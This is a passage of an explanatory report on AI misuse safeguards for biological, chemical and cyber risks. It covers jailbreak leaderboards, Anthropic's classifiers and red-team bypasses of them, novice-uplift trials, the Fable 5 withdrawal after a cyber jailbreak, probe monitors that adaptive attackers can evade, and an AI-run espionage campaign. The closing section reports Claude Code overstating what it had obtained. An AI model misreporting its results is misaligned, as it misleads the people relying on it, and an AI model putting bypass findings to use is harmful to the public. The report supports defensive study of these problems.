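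No formula converts these percentages into FAR.AI's dollar costs, because models with the same percentage can have different costs. Gray Swan's measure would be 5% if each of 1,000 attacks worked on one request in twenty, and also if 50 of them worked on every request and the rest never worked. In the first case, the model has no universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI would report a cost above $14,000. In the second, the 50 attacks are universal jailbreaks, and the cost would be close to Grok's.

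The choice of attacks and model versions can also reverse a ranking. On the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, maintained by the security company F5 Labs, the newer Grok 4.7 comes third, behind two Claude models. The two rankings alone don't show whether SpaceXAI has improved its safeguards since July or Grok resists F5 Labs' attacks better.

The industry has begun to work on a shared scale for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use. These grades would help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first. To rank models, testers would also have to agree on which attacks to try and how long to keep trying.

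## Biological weapons safeguards adopted as a precaution

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse before they knew whether the models were dangerous enough to need them. Their pre-release tests had not shown that a model would help a novice develop a biological weapon, but Bengio and colleagues report that the tests could not rule it out either.

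Anthropic adopted biological weapons safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the company's reasoning and describes each measure.

### A danger the tests could not exclude

Anthropic sets its capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025 the corresponding protections came in numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline and included training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

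The policy required Anthropic to apply the stricter ASL-3 standard unless it had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, was far enough below. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections while it was still determining whether Opus 4 needed them. It wanted them ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice in refining them.

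A developer may be unable to rule out danger because its model is dangerous, or because its tests are too easy to show whether it is. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, companies used to point out that their models scored worse than human experts on biology tests. That argument stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A high score takes away the developer's easiest way to show that a novice couldn't use the model to do laboratory work, but it doesn't prove that a novice could.

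### What Anthropic switched on, and what it left out

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that checked requests and answers in real time. To build them, Anthropic's staff wrote a "constitution" of rules that sorted uses of the model into prohibited, permissible but sensitive, and clearly permissible. They generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them.

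Several slower measures supported the classifiers. Anthropic ran more thorough checks on past conversations, paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When it learned of a new jailbreak, it planned to generate many variations and retrain the classifiers on them within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocking, but Anthropic continued to monitor their use.

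The other half of ASL-3 protected the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run Opus 4 without classifiers. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are so large, copying them at the limited speed would take a long time, which gives the security team a chance to notice.

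The ASL-3 threshold concerned all CBRN weapons, but at first the classifiers covered only biological ones. Anthropic also did not try to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few requests, or to block single facts that are commonly available. Like OpenAI, it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, because its advisers thought the main danger was repeated help over a long project. This focus leaves out anyone who needs only a few answers, as the US auditors did in their covert tests. Anthropic aimed its security controls mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing.

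### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic's researchers had published the method four months earlier, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. In an automated test of an improved version, 4.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. The improved version increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

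These results come from two versions of the system. People attacked the early version for thousands of hours, while the modest refusal rate was measured on the improved version, which had faced automated attacks. The results therefore don't establish that either version was both that hard to break and that convenient to use.

Further testing broke the first generation of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the three designs Anthropic went through next. Testers had to get answers to eight CBRN questions, and a universal jailbreak in the table is one that worked on all eight.

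| Design | Testing | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 queries | 4 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 queries | 1 | About 150 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 queries | None in the paid programme; other experts found some | About 28 |
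| The same, with detectors that read the model's internal activity | Over 1,700 hours | None | Under 4 |

If the original 23.7% is a fair starting point for the extra computing needed, the final design needs less than 1%. It also flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

The gains in strength are harder to establish. Testers found 13 attacks that drew detailed enough answers to more than five of the eight questions from the first generation, and two that did so from the second design. The second design's rate per query was less than half the first's. But with so few successes, a gap at least this favourable to the second design would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two were equally strong. The final design's clean record also calls for some caution. The early version had survived 3,000 hours of testing, yet testers who kept going still broke its successors. Experts with automated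 tools broke the third design after the paid testers had failed.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much a bypass damages a model's answers. They tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two attacks that had worked against the first classifiers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The difference between the attacks worried them because it suggests that a persistent attacker could find a method that does less damage.

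### From weapons to most of biology

By late 2026 Anthropic had replaced the single CBRN threshold with two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic was still applying the safeguards as a precaution in September 2026, sixteen months after the launch of Opus 4, the model that prompted them. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published that month, the company judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. It is less firm in the detailed assessment, where it finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold and treats this one as having passed to be on the safe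 side.

Anthropic was more definite about skilled attackers. In June it concluded that its Mythos 5 model did not reach CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so a classifier that looks only for obvious weapons questions will miss it. Anthropic therefore extended the blocking to research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

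Anthropic now releases each of these models in two forms. Mythos is for vetted users, and Fable is the same model with stricter safeguards for everyone else. When a classifier flags a biology request, the system usually passes it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. This happened with Gleave's question about sake.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that questions about biology and chemistry would go to an older model. Anthropic had expected frustration. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier.

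In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask about their symptoms or laboratory results, and students could ask about their coursework. Professional biologists gained much less because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. This work does overlap with misuse. For example, a researcher developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against.

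The 0.05% flag rate from January is therefore a poor guide to what biologists experience. It averages all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology, and it comes from classifiers that targeted a narrower range of content. Even very accurate classifiers can block a whole profession if the developer defines the content to be blocked broadly enough.

Biologists gain access to blocked content mainly by applying for vetted access. Under ASL-3, Anthropic gave exemptions to organisations that already had a relationship with it and a record of complying with its rules, which favoured established institutions over new ones. The company has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it had recently expanded when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November. The public version of the new model keeps its strong biology safeguards.

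### Do models help novices?

Whether the safeguards justify this drawback depends on how much a model would help an attacker. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* notes that some people do try to get such help. To find out how much they would gain, researchers run trials in which some participants can use an AI model and others have only the internet.

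The earliest of these trials tested written work. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), covers one by OpenAI and an exercise by the research institute RAND. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on a range of biology problems that they could solve on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory. The newest trial is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI developer Reflection compares its own model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

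| Trial | Models | Participants and task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 100 people, written tasks | Internet only | At most a mild gain, not statistically significant |
| RAND | Earlier language models | Teams planning an attack on paper | No AI | No significant difference in how viable the plans were |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leading models of 2025 | Novices, eight sets of computer tasks | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
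| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 novices, eight weeks in a laboratory | Internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Reflection | Beam, late 2026 | A few novices, planning only | Kimi K3 | No material help from either model |

Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial of its kind. Between June and August 2025, participants with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on the production of a virus. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. A group of 77 could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks.

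Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is about 0.25 to 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

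Hong and colleagues did find signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and on the one task where the team could check this, the participants who used the models most did no better.

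Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% for the AI group and 12% for the others. METR, which published an account by one of the trial's organisers, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters came closer to agreement once they had seen the result and one another's forecasts. They also thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

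### Why an old null result does not clear a new model

Much of the disagreement is about what stopped the novices. One possibility is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire at the bench and can't easily get from text. That would be a lasting obstacle, because even a better chatbot couldn't do the physical lab work for them. The other possibility is that the models gave bad advice, a problem that later models may not have.

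Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that LLMs had given participants a good deal of bad advice. With colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 participants with AI seemed to have chosen correctly but only 12 (21%) had finished, which suggested that they lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination and method, and 41% of those had finished.

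The 29 may have been the more able participants, so it cannot be assumed that everyone would have achieved 41% with good advice. But many people had clearly gone wrong before their practical skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these consequential mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, but only testing with novices can confirm this, because a correct answer from a model does not ensure that a novice can complete the laboratory work.

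Other researchers never found the laboratory barrier reassuring. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide a motivated user. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warned against relying on inexperience for security, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. However, most participants in Hong and colleagues' trial failed to complete even tasks that the organisers had simplified, which counts against the strongest form of this view.

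Reflection's trial is recent but does little to fill the gap. Its participants only wrote plans, and the stated comparison was with another AI model, so equal results could mean that neither model helps or that both do. Reflection itself mentions the small sample and a significant outlier. It has only begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Laboratory trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, which is less than developers spend on some written benchmarks, but setting up the trial took four people more than a year. METR recommends a new trial about every six months and advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop. A developer that waits for proof will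 have to either delay its model during those months or sell it without adequate protection, which is the best argument for Anthropic's decision to adopt safeguards as a precaution in 2025.

For the newest models, the published evidence comes mostly from written tests and expert opinion. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Biologists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model the top rating.

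Anthropic also reports an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of specialists in plant disease from those of generalists. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought they could not have done the work without the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much it added.

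The reviewers also noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, or presented guesses as figures. These errors matter more for novices, because users who knew enough to challenge the model caught them more often, while others carried them into their plans. A model can therefore beat experts on a test and still mislead a beginner, much as the 2025 models did.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

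Most of this evidence concerns biology. The threat models behind the ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4 focused on biological risks, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Developers have been slower to study chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

| Weapons | Uplift trials described above | Expert ratings of Mythos 5.1 (0 to 4) | Models with a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's July test |
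|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | All five | Median of 2 | None of four |
| Chemical | None | Two experts gave 3, one gave 0 | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Radiological and nuclear | None | Not part of the assessment | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Anthropic's conclusion about chemistry rests largely on three reviewers' judgments. Two thought the model was as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but the third found it a very weak assistant. The assessment's automated tests cover only biology, so they can't settle the question. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that RAND researchers tested leading models' knowledge of both subjects and found substantial expertise, but the biology trials show that a model can have such knowledge and still give little practical help.

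Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, no longer include radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's argument about fissile material and classified knowledge is persuasive for a nuclear bomb but less so for a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Some companies' safeguards in these areas are easy to bypass, but without uplift trials it is hard to say how much bypassing them would help an attacker.

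## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a bypass of its cyber safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it on 12 June, after researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass its cyber safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. The model returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had evidence that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, but when it withdrew the model, the company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

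### From release to return

Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The company had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5 and met no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials about a report by its researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its spokesperson said only that governments often ask it about security risks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan,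 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, from using either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

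The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The order also cut off users in allied countries, and Nolan reports that politicians in France and Britain cited it as a reason to depend less on American AI companies.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend and spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back the next day with an extra classifier.

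### Was the bypass dangerous?

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and dismissed the problem as isolated.

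Officials had some reason to be alarmed because of the abilities the safeguards were meant to restrict. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities. An administration official said the government did not see other models as comparable threats because they were less capable than Mythos. The news outlet Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

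Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had obtained only routine defensive work from the bypass. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The bypass had also produced one demonstration of an exploit, which all eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

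This is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have produced, because a bypass that works on easy problems may also work on hard ones. Anthropic, which was judging its own product, says the technique exposed none of the model's exceptional abilities, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security and a specialist in the disclosure of software flaws, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had used the model as ordinary defenders would. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that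 it could make AI companies less open with the government in future.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI tests AI models for the Department of Commerce, which had issued the order.

AISI had bypassed the safeguards before Amazon did. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points to a passage in the document that Anthropic published with the model. According to that passage, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anyone who had read the document therefore knew that a skilled team could break the safeguards. On the public evidence, Amazon's finding was minor, and shutting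 down the model for everyone was out of proportion to it. But officials who received urgent calls from six companies in one night had no standing procedure for checking how serious the finding was.

### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

A consultant hired to test a bank's network and a criminal who wants to rob the bank may send a model the same request. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes this dual use, in which one capability serves both attack and defence, as inherent in cybersecurity work with language models.

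*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that frontier models are inconsistent in which cybersecurity requests they refuse. It proposes that developers base refusals on the content of a request, with settings that each organisation can adjust to the risk it will accept.

In early July, Anthropic published the categories that it trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish:

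| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
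| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Even the prohibited category contains some legitimate work, since defenders regularly practise evading their own detection systems. Anthropic blocks the whole category because attackers gain far more from such help than defenders do. In the high-risk category, whether a use is legitimate or criminal depends on who is asking and whose permission they have, and a classifier can't reliably determine either from the text.

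The boundary between permitted and blocked work on software flaws also shifts over time. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, because defenders benefit from fixing them, but it wants to block the discovery of harder ones. When a competitor releases a better model, more flaws fall into the first group, so a classifier trained in June may by December be blocking work that other models do routinely.

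### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a harmful request that looks slightly less suspicious than usual should still be blocked. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. As with biology, it accepted that this would frustrate customers.

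The margin also changes what a successful jailbreak means. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two lesser kinds:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked, but the answer lies in the safety margin or in ambiguous territory just beyond it.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour and little else.

Anthropic classified Amazon's bypass, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June, as minor. It said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently did not count AISI's as one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 also withstood FAR.AI's test in July.

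The more harmless material a developer blocks as a safety margin, the more opportunities researchers have to get an answer that was meant to be blocked and report a jailbreak. An official who hears about the jailbreak by telephone may not be able to tell whether it produced dangerous material or only harmless material from the margin.

### One harmful request in 100,000

The cost of a safety margin depends mostly on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

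Harmful requests blocked: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

Harmless requests blocked: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, but harmless requests are so much more common that only about one in a thousand blocked requests is harmful. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000.

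As the margin widens, the safeguard soon blocks many more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. In a hypothetical case, a wider margin raises the share of harmful requests caught from 99% to 99.9% but doubles the false-positive rate to 2%. If 10 in a million requests are harmful, the wider margin stops an average of 0.09 more harmful requests per million and blocks another 10,000 harmless ones, or about 110,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That may be worthwhile if the harmful request would have led to an attack on a power grid, but it is a poor trade if the attacker could have got the same answer from a free model.

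The mistakes can also mainly affect one profession, as biologists found. If 20,000 of the million requests concern security, and all the false positives are among them, the classifier blocks half of all legitimate security requests while its overall false-positive rate is still 1%.

At these rates, closing the account behind every blocked request would punish roughly a thousand innocent users for each attacker. Anthropic's fallback to a less capable model, in this case Opus 4.8, is a milder response that suits such weak evidence.

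### Google's cheaper monitors

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem in tests of activation probes as monitors for cyber misuse. These probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes a request. The model produces this activity anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model check the request. Anthropic's latest biology classifiers include detectors of the same general kind.

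The researchers compared several probes with Gemini models they had instructed to act as classifiers. The table shows the probe they selected for further work and one of the Gemini models.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
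| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Disguised attacks from automated red-teaming missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe wrongly flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so nearly fifty times as often. Both systems distinguished programming from hacking fairly well but were much worse at distinguishing defence from attack, which is the dual-use problem.

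Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. Even with this weighting, a 0.7% false-positive rate would mean blocking about 7,000 harmless requests in the example above to catch nine of the ten harmful ones.

Combining the two methods gave the best results. A probe handled the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the combination made fewer errors overall than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. A simple older probe design missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, while the selected probe, designed for long documents, missed 3%.

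Google has since put probes into public versions of Gemini. The probes make it affordable to check all traffic, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to them.

### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic trained Fable 5's additional classifier specifically on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

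The figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how many other attacks the classifier would catch. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic's categories list as benign. The company has not said how many more. If Anthropic is right that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, programmers are being interrupted more often to block something that was never dangerous, and the fix did more to end the dispute than to prevent attacks.

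Anthropic also promised the government that it would give designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff to help test them, and promptly report significant jailbreaks. These commitments are voluntary, but an administration official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

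CNAS proposes a more predictable process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and assess the risk before the government chose a response. Neutral testers would then have examined the question about weaker models, ideally before the order was issued.

### Scoring a jailbreak

In June, people used the word "jailbreak" to mean very different things, even within Anthropic. When a researcher publicly claimed another bypass of Fable 5, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. The "minor jailbreaks" in the company's 30 June post would not meet that definition.

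Anthropic's proposed remedy is a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
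| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or remains confidential | Already public |

The scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the provisional level, for example if the weakness will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is.

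Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score CJS-0 because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. By this logic, Amazon's bypass would also rank at or near the bottom.

That result deserves some suspicion, because the scale gives decisive weight to the argument that Anthropic had just been making to the government in its own defence. But CNAS published similar criteria four days before Anthropic outlined its own, and CNAS also treats help that is already available elsewhere as less severe. In addition, CNAS considers whether a jailbreak survives a long agentic task or works only for a single exchange. Anthropic's draft does not score this separately, although serious attacks usually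 take many steps.

A scale that measures a jailbreak's capability gain against other models could understate the danger when safeguards are poor across the industry. If two companies' models can do the same dangerous thing without effective safeguards, each company can cite the other's model to justify a low score for a jailbreak of its own. The scale is still useful for deciding which repair is most urgent.

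The idea has spread beyond Anthropic since July. Ferreira describes the Frontier Model Forum's November proposal as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its proposal has a better chance of becoming a common standard than one company's draft. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of scoring software flaws. In that field, security teams came to supplement severity scores with separate estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's last two criteria only partly address that likelihood.

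### Where to report a jailbreak

Amazon could take its finding straight to senior officials, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August that most researchers have no safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak even to the company whose model they have broken. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to offer any concrete route. For CBRN jailbreaks, both companies required researchers to be admitted to a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement that could keep the finding secret indefinitely, even after the flaw was fixed. It was also unclear whether the agreements allowed researchers to warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

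Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI offered an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to send evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. Researchers also take a legal risk, since testing for harmful answers breaks the companies' terms of use and the usual protections for security researchers may not apply.

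The companies have reasons for some of these restrictions. Confidentiality agreements make it less likely that a jailbreak becomes public before the developer has fixed it. Google maintains that a reporting programme is the wrong tool because such weaknesses take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, pointing out that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also suspect that companies want to avoid a written record of a known danger because it could help people who later sue. Both find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better treatment, but readers can easily check their description of the rules against the companies' published terms.

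The best reporting channel Barton-Cooper and Gleave found was one that Anthropic opened after the Fable 5 episode. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay, and it does not cover biological or chemical weapons, for which Anthropic kept its restrictive rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure, since the risks in biology are no smaller.

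They want every developer to run a similar channel year-round for all the most serious harms, and to publish its criteria for grading reports. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company at once and let the researcher publish after a limited delay. Software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's existing process, but it works only if developers choose to respond.

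## Misuse that developers and governments have detected

Developers can search their own records for people who misuse their models, and governments hear from victims of attacks. Since 2025 both have reported serious misuse of commercial models, including cyberattacks, surveillance and some worrying biological research.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

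Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Anthropic inferred this figure from the pace and pattern of requests but doesn't explain what it is a percentage of. It can't be working time, because people contributed only about 3–5% of that time in the two examples Anthropic describes in detail. The model also claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

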